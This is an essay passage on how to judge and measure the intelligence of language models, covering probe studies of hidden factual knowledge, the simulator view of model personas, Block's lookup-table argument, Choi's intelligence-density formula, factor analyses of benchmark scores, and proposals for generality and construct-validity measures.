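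The definition has become fairly influential. *Just aware enough* (2026) adopts it in a proposal for evaluating awareness in artificial systems, partly because it guards against crediting a system with too much or too little. But while the definition excludes cases where the prompt contains the answer, it doesn't exclude cases where the prompt contains a method for finding it. The code interpreter that runs a chess engine supplied by the user meets both conditions, because its move changes with the position and stays the same when someone renames a variable in the engine. It would therefore count as able to play chess.

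*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines assistance as a change to the input that reduces the work a system needs to do, or improves its performance for the same amount of work, without changing what the system has stored. The supplied engine counts as assistance under this definition, but a good hint and a clear question do too, so someone still has to decide how much assistance is too much.

Discarding outputs can also inflate a model's success rate. Suppose a model is consistently right on 60 of 100 questions and consistently wrong on 5, while its answers to the other 35 depend on trivial details of wording. Those 35 fail the second condition, so the tester discards them and finds that the model succeeded on 60 of 65 attempts, or 92%. Harding and Sharadin anticipate something like this. They want testers to specify the test in advance, and they trust the result less when the model tried on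 only a narrow range of questions.

The car wash question is a harder case. Walking would be the right advice for an errand to a bakery 50 meters away. A model that recommends walking in both cases fails the first condition, so by this test it wasn't trying to work out what the errand required, and its mistake is weak evidence about whether it could. This conclusion seems too generous to the model, because failing to notice what a question is about is a large part of what people mean by stupidity.

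A program that prints "cat" forever is an extreme case of the problem. It never tries to add, so no output ever contradicts the claim that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin discuss a related case in which training has perfectly removed a model's tendency to produce hate speech. They suggest amending the account to require that some suitable action be practically available to the model, and they measure availability by how likely the model is to take it. This excludes the "cat" program, but it also means that a model has less of an ability as it becomes less likely to use it, which makes the account's intended distinction between capability and performance less clear.

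### Facts that a model recognizes but doesn't produce

Harding and Sharadin accept that outputs sometimes aren't enough to determine what a model is doing, and that researchers then have to look inside it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues did this for factual knowledge in *Inside-Out* (2025). They tested three fairly small open models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B) on about 1,700 questions with a single clear answer, such as who wrote a book or which company makes a product.

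For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. A language model marked every answer as right or wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then measured how well various scores, all computed from the model, ranked right answers above wrong ones:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

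Three of the scores were external, meaning they used only the model's token probabilities: the probability of producing the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of the token "True" after a prompt about whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a probe, a simple classifier applied to the numbers inside the model as it processes a question and an answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions.

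One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. In 3 of 8 pairs of right and wrong answers, Gemma was more likely to produce the right one. The "True" question ranked the right answer higher in 5 of the 8 pairs, and the probe did so in all 8.

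The probe beat the best external score for all three models on all four kinds of fact. The average relative gap was 40% (0.70 versus 0.50, for example), with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% when counting only the questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

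This is good evidence for Gwern's claim that failures don't prove ignorance, but it also shows that failures are usually a decent guide to what a model doesn't know. All 1,000 answers were wrong on 56% of the questions, and the probe detected full knowledge in only about one in six of those cases. A better probe might detect more.

It is less clear whether these facts amount to hidden ability. Picking the right answer from a list is easier than recalling it. The study also used only one wording per question and three external scores, so a different prompt might have brought out some of the missing answers. If no prompt would, the model contains information that it can't use to answer. *Foundational Challenges* describes a conception of capability under which this would still count as an ability. Under that conception, a model can add if any circuit inside it can perform addition, even if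 the circuit is inactive. A user who needs the answer will probably prefer a stricter conception.

When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. These results come from models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and the large difference between Gemma and Llama is a reason not to assume the same gap in the much larger models of 2026.

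### The program and its characters

In the 2022 essay "Simulators", the pseudonymous writer Janus argued that people often judge the character a model is producing when they mean to judge the model. A model trained to predict text learns to continue documents by all sorts of people, including confused ones. When the prompt looks like the work of a confused student, a good prediction continues the confusion, so a foolish answer may be an accurate portrayal of that student.

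A small calculation shows how much this could matter. If a prompt leaves it open who is writing, the expected score is

S(x) = Σ P(c | x) × s(x, c), summed over all characters c

where P(c | x) is the probability that input x leads the program to produce character c, and s(x, c) is that character's score. Suppose an expert would score 0.9 and a layperson 0.2. If the expert appears 30% of the time, the expected score is 0.41. A preamble that raises this to 95% lifts the score to 0.865, although the program and its characters are exactly as before.

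*LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, a LessWrong post, adds that a model's computing power sets an upper limit on how able its characters can be, but no lower limit. An extremely powerful model could be superhuman at portraying people of average intelligence. Judging it by those characters' intelligence would make it seem average despite its extraordinary skill at portraying them.

Janus has compared GPT to a machine that takes a still picture and opens a window onto a world that continues from it. If the people in that world behave stupidly, it makes sense to try another picture before blaming the machine. But Janus also points out that GPT's characters, unlike people in such a world, don't have their own brains. They have only a short text to start from, so GPT has to do most of their thinking. If a character who is supposed to be a brilliant physicist gets the physics wrong, the mistake may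 well show GPT's limits.

The idea fits the GPT-3 of 2020 best, because it was trained mainly to continue text. Developers have since trained chat models to produce one character by default, a knowledgeable and helpful assistant. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommends walking to the car wash, nothing in the prompt suggests a foolish character, so the mistake shows at least that the program produces a less sensible assistant than its developers wanted.

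A model may be capable of a better answer than the one it gives. Harding and Sharadin argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers guide further training, mostly changes what a model tries to do and leaves its abilities alone. They note that it changes the weights relatively little and that further training easily undoes its effects. Their claim is plausible for training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It is less obviously true of the reinforcement learning on mathematics and code that developers now use, since researchers disagree about whether that adds new abilities.

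Assistants still vary with the prompt. Claude's language tends to be about as sophisticated as the user's, and GPT-4.5 passed as human when its prompt gave it a suitable persona. So "how intelligent is this model?" can be a question about the default assistant, which a customer has reason to care about, or about the best character the program can produce, which someone worried about misuse has reason to care about. Judging by the best character is a version of judging by the best answer, so it also requires a limit on how much the prompt may contribute.

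### Skill and the process that acquires it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is the product of intelligence, and that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A developer can get almost any level of skill by supplying enough training data or hand-written rules, so skill alone is weak evidence of how well the system learns. On this view, a program with fixed weights has skill, but intelligence belongs to the process that acquired that skill.

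*On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) takes nearly the opposite position. Ng defines intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and generate more of them. A system is intelligent to within a tolerance ε if none of a chosen set of judges can distinguish its examples from genuine ones by more than ε. Ng concludes that a language model with fixed weights and no randomness is intelligent in any domain where it consistently gives correct answers, even though it can't learn. In Ng's view, learning changes how intelligent a system is, and how quickly it learns is a separate quality.

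Ng defines intelligence relative to a concept. Ng cites pigeons that learned in 15 to 30 days to classify images of breast tissue with up to 95% accuracy. Under this definition, the pigeons are intelligent at that task but not at programming. This matches how people talk about skills, but Ng also accepts a species producing offspring as a valid expression of intelligence, and few people use the word so broadly. The level of intelligence also depends on the choice of concept and judges, so a fixed program has many levels rather than one.

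The disagreement is partly about words, since both sides can agree on what skill a program has and how much training it took. But a language model doesn't fit neatly on the skill side of Chollet's distinction between skill and the efficiency of acquiring it. It can pick up a new task from examples in the prompt while its weights stay fixed, as GPT-3 did when it was shown how to answer nonsense questions with "yo be real". A tester could measure how efficiently the fixed program acquires skills by counting the examples it needs before it succeeds, but the result would still depend on outputs and on which new tasks the tester chose.

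### Block's table of answers

In 1981, Ned Block argued against the view that conversational intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. His argument supposes that we have all of a model's outputs, so any remaining uncertainty about its abilities can't come from having too few.

1. In a conversation of limited length, say an hour, people can type only a finite number of different things.
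2. Programmers with unlimited time could therefore write out a sensible reply to every possible conversation so far, and store all of these replies in a table.
3. A machine that looked up the conversation so far and printed the stored reply would respond sensibly to anything.
4. Such a machine would not be intelligent. It only looks things up, and any intelligence in the replies belongs to the programmers.

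Therefore the capacity to respond sensibly isn't enough for intelligence. It also matters how the machine produces its responses.

The first three premises are hard to dispute if the table only has to be possible in principle. A language model's input domain is also finite, so a table could in principle reproduce any model's outputs. The last premise rests on intuition, and not everybody accepts it. Under Ng's definition, a system that relies on memorization or exhaustive lists can be intelligent if its outputs are good enough. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) follows Alan Turing in holding that whether we take a system to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence really is. Someone with this view can grant that Block's machine is a mere table and care only about how people will treat it.

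Most critics object to the table's size instead. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, considers conversations of 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10⁴⁰⁰ of these, and the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The table could be smaller than that, because most of these conversations are gibberish and could share one stock reply. But even with only 100 sensible choices for each word, 10²⁰⁰ conversations remain.

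Block's conclusion holds even if nobody can build the table, because it concerns what intelligence is. If a table the size of many universes would be unintelligent, then intelligence isn't the same thing as sensible output. But the table's size does affect what we can infer from sensible output. In "The Turing Test as Interactive Proof" (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued that a machine of realistic size that keeps responding sensibly to unpredictable questions almost certainly has some general method of producing responses.

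The reasoning is simple. Suppose that there are N equally likely questions and that a table has room for M of them. The chance that k random questions are all in the table is

(M / N)ᵏ

A table with 10⁸⁰ entries would be very unlikely to answer even one question drawn at random from 10²⁰⁰ possibilities, but real questions are much more predictable. If a table of common questions covered half of what people usually ask, it would pass a test of five ordinary questions about 3% of the time and a test of twenty about once in a million. Rapaport borrows a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. The table would do best in friendly conversation, since a determined prober will avoid common questions.

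GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up about 2.8 × 10¹² bits at 16 bits each. If about 100 tokens make sense at each point in a text, there are about 10²⁰ sensible inputs of only ten tokens, or more than 30 million for every bit of the weights. GPT-3 can't have stored a separate answer for each of them. So when a pretrained model like GPT-3 does well on a wide range of unpredictable inputs, it must be using something more general than a list of stored answers.

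"Something more general" may not be very impressive, though. BERT's method of looking for shared words was also compact and applied to sentences it had never seen. A model may also memorize the answers to popular tests and use a crude method everywhere else. Shieber's reply establishes that enough varied successes must come from a general method, but not how good that method is. Shieber also concedes something to Block by relying on the size of the machine, which is a fact about its inside. Anyone who has a model's weights can look up the size of the file.

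### A formula for memorizing and knowing

Choi turns the contrast between a table and a compact program into a measure, which he calls intelligence density:

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

N(S) is the number of independent outputs that system S can produce in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help to shorten the description of the other. C(S) is the length in bits of the system's full description, including its program and data. If a system stores each answer separately, its description gets longer as the domain grows, and its density falls toward zero. Choi says that such a system memorizes. If the description stays the same length while the number of outputs grows without limit, the density also grows without limit, and Choi says that the system knows the domain.

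Multiplication is his main example. By his estimate, the method taught in schools takes about 800 bits to describe, including the single-digit multiplication table. If we count pairs of numbers as he does, and give a lookup table just enough bits for each product, the densities are:

| Numbers of up to | Lookup table | School method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 digits | 0.0001 | 0.017 |
| 3 digits | 0.000001 | 0.025 |
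| 100 digits | practically zero | 0.83 |

The formula captures a real difference between storing answers and working them out. By Choi's figures, Block's machine has a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, so the formula classifies it as a memorizer. Choi also contends that the machine would fail on questions that combine several domains, but this misses Block's point, because Block stipulates that the table contains a reply to every conversation.

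The formula is a seriously flawed measure of intelligence because it ignores whether outputs are correct. Choi informally describes knowing as producing correct outputs, but he treats correctness as a separate question and regards a system that generates endless wrong answers as a badly calibrated generalizer rather than an unintelligent one. A program that repeats whatever anyone types would therefore score extremely well, since its description is tiny and its outputs are as numerous and independent as its inputs. Choi acknowledges that a source of true randomness also passes, so Harding and Sharadin's example of a model that picks every token at random would score very well too. He responds that correctness decides whether a system's generative capacity is directed at a domain. That is sensible, but it requires scoring the outputs over a chosen domain, which brings back the problem of choosing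 inputs.

The formula also relies on a domain that grows forever, but a pretrained model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so strictly the model's density can't grow without limit. Choi still lists language models as knowing, and calls the infinite limit a convenient idealization. His practical test is to ask for something too large for stored answers to cover, such as the product of two very long numbers, and check whether each step of the working follows from the last by a regular rule.

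There is some evidence that testers can learn more from a model's written working than from its score. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined transcripts from tests that had become too easy to separate the best models. The transcripts still contained information about capability, and in some domains that information was in the models' reasoning and tool use. But the written working is also output, so a large enough lookup table could store it too.

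Choi compares a circuit built to add numbers of a fixed length with a general procedure for addition. The two give identical answers on numbers of that length. Choi says that the procedure knows addition and the circuit only computes it, because longer numbers would require a bigger circuit. Choi meant his measure to answer Block, but it implies, as Block argued, that two systems can match on every output and still differ in intelligence.

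## Whether abilities rise together enough to justify one number

People who judge models by their outputs alone can best defend a single number by arguing that the choice of tests may hardly matter. Models A and B swapped ranks when proofs counted for more, because A was better at proofs and B at puzzles. If models that were better at proofs were nearly always better at puzzles too, almost any choice of tests and weights would produce the same ranking.

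Correlation measures how far this is true. It is 1 if scores on two tests rise in perfect step from one model to the next, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and negative if models that do better on one test tend to do worse on the other. Suppose that every pair of tests has the same correlation r, and that two testers each average n tests, put on a common scale, with no test in common. The correlation between their averages is then

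n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With ten tests each, this comes to 0.91 if r is 0.5, but only 0.53 if r is 0.1. Whether one number is good enough therefore depends partly on how strongly different abilities correlate, which has to be measured.

### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in many cultures. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on different tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

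Spearman explained the pattern by a single shared quantity, the general factor, or g. On this view, a person's score on test i is

score = aᵢ × g + sᵢ

The loading aᵢ measures how strongly the test depends on g, and sᵢ covers everything specific to that test, including luck. If the specific parts are unrelated to g and to each other, and all scores are on a standard scale, the correlation between tests i and j is aᵢ × aⱼ. In a made-up example, the loadings are 0.9 for vocabulary, 0.8 for arithmetic, 0.7 for puzzles and 0.6 for memory:

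| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Puzzles | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Memory | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

In the table, vocabulary's correlation with puzzles is 1.125 times arithmetic's, and the same ratio holds for their correlations with memory. Spearman took this kind of regularity as evidence for a single factor. The factor's share of the variance is the average of the squared loadings, which is 57.5% here. For real tests taken by people, Ilić and Gignac give 40 to 50%.

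### Thomson's many small abilities

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson pointed out that a table like this doesn't require any general ability. Suppose that the mind has 1,000 small, unrelated abilities and that each test draws on a random selection of them. If vocabulary draws on 810 and arithmetic on 640, they will share about 518, and the overlap alone produces a correlation of

518 / √(810 × 640) = 0.72

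If the puzzles draw on 490 of the abilities and the memory test on 360, all the other correlations also match the table. Factor analysis estimates the loadings from the correlations, so it would find the same g as before, even though no single ability in the mind corresponds to it.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes g as a statistical regularity from g as the cause of that regularity. A defender of a single score needs only the regularity, because the formula for two testers' averages uses the correlations, whatever their cause. The regularity is strong in people. Krakauer cites research in which general factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95. The cause matters more to anyone trying to improve a mind or a program. If Spearman is right, raising g improves performance on every test that depends on it, whereas if Thomson is right,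 improving one small ability helps only with the tests that draw on that ability.

### Intelligence as a bundle, like strength

Scott Alexander defends a single scale with an everyday comparison between intelligence and strength in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He argues that concepts are bundles of useful correlations. The claim that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother is shorthand for many claims about boxing, lifting weights and grip, which will probably all be true or all be false. Whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no objective answer, since one might box better and the other lift more. Similarly, Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler, but it may be impossible to rank him against Beethoven. Alexander thinks people could fairly argue for dropping the word "strength" if arm strength had nothing to do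 with grip strength or winning fights.

Alexander cites a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and math scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, and compares it with a correlation of 0.76 between the grip strength of people's two hands. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.72 means that when two students are picked at random, the one with the better math score also has the better verbal score about 76% of the time. One score therefore helps predict the other, but about one pair in four would rank differently on the two tests. Alexander accepts that the match is imperfect. He notes that the chess champion Garry Kasparov once scored 135 on an IQ test, which is low for the best player in the world but high for someone selected only for chess.

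This position conflicts less with the argument about pretrained models than it may seem to. Like dominance, it ranks some pairs of systems and leaves others unranked. It is less strict than dominance because one system can be more intelligent than another without doing better on every input.

### Factor analyses of language models

Alexander also observes that GPT-4 beats GPT-3 and GPT-2 on both parts of the SAT. To test whether such patterns hold more widely, Ilić and Gignac used a method psychologists use to study people. They took models' scores on 12 tests from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. After removing near-duplicates from the 3,862 entries, they had 591 models. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance in scores, more than is usual in people. They got very similar results when they kept 1,599 or 2,415 models. However, several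 of the tests were parts of one large multiple-choice exam, and a shared format may have raised the correlations. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement.

Other studies have found factors of a similar size. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed ten tests widely treated as measures of a model's intelligence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, used 19 sets of puzzles, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. Kearns also summarizes earlier studies by Burnell and colleagues and by Ruan and colleagues, which the table includes.

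| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance for the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 34 | 33% of shared variance |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | about 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of shared variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

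The percentages aren't strictly comparable. Shared variance leaves out whatever is specific to one test, so a factor's share of it is larger than its share of the total. Ruan and colleagues and Krakauer also used principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much variance as possible. If k tests all have correlation r with each other, the largest component's share is

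r + (1 − r) / k

If five tests were completely unrelated, the largest component would therefore still explain 20% of the variance. Krakauer's 90% is also the least reliable figure in the table, because only 19 of the study's 39 models had scores on all five tests.

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines 41 tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Most models have scores on only some of the tests, so Epoch AI estimates how hard each test is from models with scores on more than one, and gives a model more credit for doing well on harder tests. For a subset of its tests, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different tests. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. Epoch AI warns that correlations will be higher between tests whose scores come from models with a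 wide range of release dates, since a model from 2019 and one from 2025 will rank in the same order on almost any test.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for further dimensions in scores on 39 tests. The largest component captured about half of the variance, and the second was borderline statistically significant. Models scored high on the second if they were good at working as agents, for example by operating a computer, but relatively poor at vision and advanced math. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were from OpenAI. Two testers who weighted agent tasks and math differently could therefore easily disagree about how Claude compares with OpenAI's models, even though they would agree about most other comparisons.

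Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, measured how much such choices matter on a later version of the Hugging Face leaderboard. They analyzed more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions on six tests, and preferred a description with one general factor plus a separate factor for each test. Ranking the models by the general factor gave an order that had a correlation of 0.86 with the leaderboard's ranking by average score, but only one model in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%. The choice of method therefore affected the order of the best models, which people care about most, much more than the broad order.

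Abilities can fail to rise together on unusual tests. *AwarenessBench* (2026) covers a range of cognitive functions related to awareness. Correlations between these functions ranged from −0.70 to 0.91, and three functions were negatively correlated with most of the others. A general factor found in standard tests of knowledge, math and code therefore may not extend to other kinds of tests.

### Size, release dates and shared recipes

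A shared cause can make unrelated abilities rise together, just as shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Language models have at least two counterparts to age, their release date and their size.

Krakauer removed the effect of release date by fitting a straight line to each test's scores over time and analyzing how far each model was above or below it. The largest component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between the five tests stayed positive. So the general factor isn't just a result of newer models being better at everything.

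Krakauer also subtracted the largest component from the original scores. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as specialization hidden beneath the general factor. But the subtraction itself produces most of this effect. The component weights the five tests almost equally, so each model's remaining scores must sum to roughly zero. If those remaining scores vary by the same amount on every test, their average correlation must be −1/4, whether or not the models specialize. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative, and they include hard math with hard science questions and grade-school math with short coding problems.

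Kearns argues that the general factor is really a stand-in for size, measured by the number of weights. The thesis compares three statistical models of ability:

- A latent factor model explains the scores by a few hidden abilities, plus an error specific to each test.
- An observational scaling law, the approach of Ruan and colleagues, uses principal components as the abilities and makes no separate allowance for error.
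- Kearns's own structured capabilities model has hidden abilities and errors, but also lets a model's size influence the abilities. It corrects for the way scores flatten out near the level of guessing and near 100%.

In the latent factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. In Kearns's structured capabilities model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%, and Kearns concludes that the single factor was illusory. Kearns also reports a version that corrects for flattening but leaves out size. Its largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, so allowing for size can't have broken up the general factor. The three factors in Kearns's model all rise with size, so they are probably correlated with each other. When Kearns predicted scores on puzzle sets left out of the analysis, the structured capabilities model had a lower average error than principal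 components, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Other numbers in the thesis suggest that size is an important cause but not the only one. Size accounted for 12% to 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the puzzle set. If size were all that two puzzle sets had in common, their correlation could hardly exceed 0.52, but the average was 0.64. After Kearns subtracted the scores that size predicted, the average correlation was still 0.48. Some of the remaining correlation may come from the amount and quality of the training data, which the analysis doesn't include.

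Developers may also produce a general factor by deciding to improve everything at once. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In the "deep" case, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Test scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI treats the second component as weak evidence for the contingent case, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents without its models also becoming exceptional at advanced math. Anthropic's models have since become very good at math, as the Jacobian counterexample shows. That fits the contingent case if Anthropic worked on math specifically, and the deep case if it didn't.

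Models are also less independent of each other than people are. As Hardy and colleagues point out, many leaderboard entries are modified copies of a few base models, so 4,000 models provide much less evidence than 4,000 unrelated test-takers would.

### A strong factor with uneven models

Even a perfect correlation between tests wouldn't show that a model is equally good at everything. Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on algebra, and 20%, 30% and 40% on reading clocks. The correlation between the tests is 1 and a single factor accounts for all the variance, but every model scores 50 points lower on clocks. Factor analysis compares each model's score on a test with the average score on that test, so a weakness that all the models share doesn't show up in the results.

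One number is enough to rank these three models, because each is better than the last at both tasks. But no position on the models' scale describes a person who scores 60% on algebra and 90% on clocks, because that person is worse than the weakest model at algebra and better than the strongest at clocks. A general factor among models therefore gives little support to claims that a model has reached or passed human intelligence.

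Test totals also hide variation within each test. A model can answer reworded questions differently and still get almost the same total, as happened in the studies of prompt wording, in which case the correlations between tests barely change. The general factor describes differences between models, while the argument about pretrained models depends on differences in one model's scores between inputs, and both can be large at once.

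### The case against any single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject a single scale for intelligence. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments.
2. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and a system can do well with some and badly with others.
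3. There is no uniquely correct way to sort them into a list of tasks.
4. Even with an agreed list, there are no uniquely correct weights for the tasks.
5. For any formula that combines the scores into one number, there is another formula that is about equally plausible and gives a very different result.

Therefore any single scale of general intelligence is arbitrary.

The third and fourth premises are hard to dispute, because many sensible people disagree about whether motor skills belong on the list or how much memory should count. But they don't establish the fifth. Two formulas with different tasks and weights can still give nearly the same results when the scores are highly correlated. Chilson and Schwitzgebel partly recognize this when they write that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that the correlations are weak.

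Standard tests of language models correlate fairly strongly with one another. If every pair correlated at Epoch AI's median of 0.73, the average of ten tests would have a correlation of about 0.96 with the average of ten others, so the two averages would rank most pairs of models the same way. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also cite the psychologist Howard Gardner's claim that people's intellectual skills correlate poorly, which is hard to reconcile with an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50 across mental tests. They could reply that these tests leave out much of what brains do, including their own examples of seeing objects in a cluttered room, grasping with five fingers and responding to emotional cues.

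The fifth premise is much more plausible for systems of different kinds. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that people can't detect electrical fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and that it would be unfair for a dolphin to judge us by tasks suited to dolphins. We can't use correlations among language models to weigh a dolphin's abilities against a person's, or a person's against a model's. Hardy and colleagues' results show that the premise is also plausible for models close together at the top of a ranking. The correlation evidence therefore supports a rough scale for language models trained in similar ways, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right to reject a single scale for every possible mind.

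They argue that a bizarre failure on one task, or a small range of tasks, doesn't show that an AI lacks general intelligence. They compare image classifiers that mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle with people who fall for optical illusions, which nobody takes as evidence that people lack general intelligence. They also argue that a high IQ score doesn't show that an AI has abilities as broad as a person's. In their view, puzzle-solving may go with wider abilities in people, but this is a correlation within one species.

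Both conclusions seem right about what would settle the matter, but a single test can still provide a fair amount of evidence. If scores on two tests correlate at 0.73, one accounts for about 53% of the variance in the other. A high score on a coding test is then a decent reason to expect a good score in math, provided the model was trained like the others and not specifically for the coding test. The same reasoning applies to an IQ test only if someone has checked what IQ scores correlate with in models.

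### Measuring evenness separately

An average score combines how hard the tasks are that a system can do with how evenly it does them. In 2021 José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a metric that separates the two, and *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) restates the idea. A tester arranges tasks by difficulty h and plots ψ(h), the system's success rate at each difficulty. A system whose success rate falls from 1 to 0 over a narrow range of difficulties is general, because it can do nearly everything easier than its limit. A system that fails some easy tasks and passes some hard ones is less general.

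One way to calculate the two quantities is

capability C = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread² = 2 ∫ h × ψ(h) dh − C²

with generality defined as 1 divided by the spread. The spread measures how widely scattered the difficulties are at which success turns to failure. For example, suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. Model D does every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond it. Model E does half of the tasks at every difficulty. Model F does every task up to difficulty 8 and none beyond it.

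| Model | Average success | Capability | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 50% | 5 | 0 |
| E | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| F | 80% | 8 | 0 |

D and E have the same average and the same capability, but D never fails a task within its range, while E fails half of the easiest ones. F is more capable than D and just as even. (With a spread of zero, generality is infinite, so the spread itself is easier to read.)

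The formula that Dhar and colleagues print doesn't keep the two quantities apart. Their squared spread is

∫ (h − h̄)² × ψ(h) dh

where h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks the system succeeds at. This gives 10.4 for D, 41.7 for E and 42.7 for F. By this formula F is slightly less general than E, simply because F can do harder tasks.

A spread that does keep them apart measures jaggedness directly, but it depends on how the tester ranks difficulty. If difficulty means how often people fail, a model that proves theorems and misreads clocks has a large spread. If it means how often models fail, reading clocks counts as harder, and the same model looks much more even. Some researchers try to make difficulty less arbitrary by labeling each test item with the abilities it requires. The tester still has to choose which tasks to include at each level of difficulty.

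### Generality and networks of measures

Dhar and colleagues want evaluators to ask how general models are instead of how intelligent they are. They identify three assumptions behind intelligence testing: that we want systems that can do many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence, and that intelligence is a real property that explains success. They argue that only the first is necessary. They also show that models with higher scores on ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, aren't necessarily the ones whose answers people prefer in side-by-side comparisons.

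Their main illustration compares two engineers who build robots to play sports. The first assumes a fixed set of tasks and trains a robot only on handball and badminton, so it fails at polo. The second aims for generality and trains a robot on all three sports, and it does well. But the second engineer has also chosen a list of tasks, though a longer one, and the robot might be very bad at chess.

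The proposal avoids arguments about what intelligence really is, and that may be reason enough to adopt it, but the evaluator still has to choose the tasks. Dhar and colleagues first define generality as expected performance over a distribution of tasks, which is a weighted mean. They then argue that a mean can't distinguish systems like D and E, and define generality by the spread instead. The two quantities differ, and both depend on which tasks are counted.

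Other researchers would keep words like "reasoning" but ask for more evidence before applying them to a model. They want evidence of what psychologists call construct validity, meaning that a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) argues that a score at best measures performance on a particular dataset and problem. Any broader conclusion, it argues, needs further assumptions, which researchers should state and support. If the evidence for an assumption is weak, they should narrow the conclusion.

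Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, applies an approach that the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced in 1955. A nomological network is a set of expected relationships between abilities and tests, and an ability gets its meaning from its place in the network. For reasoning, the procedure has four steps:

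1. List the tasks that make up reasoning, such as continuing sequences and solving syllogisms, and state how reasoning should relate to other abilities. In Freiesleben's example, it should go with working memory but be independent of emotional intelligence.
2. Build a test for each task. Check that the questions are representative, that the scores agree with other tests of the same task, and that they predict the practical results people want to use them for.
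3. Combine the tests into a reasoning score, calculate it for many models, and check whether its correlations with other scores match the expectations.
4. If they don't match, revise either the tests or the network.

Freiesleben recommends starting with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the classification of human abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues used to score GPT-5, so that words like "reasoning" keep roughly their ordinary meaning. But the theory may not fit models. A model with excellent reasoning and very poor working memory would contradict it, and it isn't obvious whether the tests or the theory would be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first. He also accepts that researchers who use different theories of how abilities relate mean different things by "reasoning", so a claim validated this way is still relative to the stated choice of theory.

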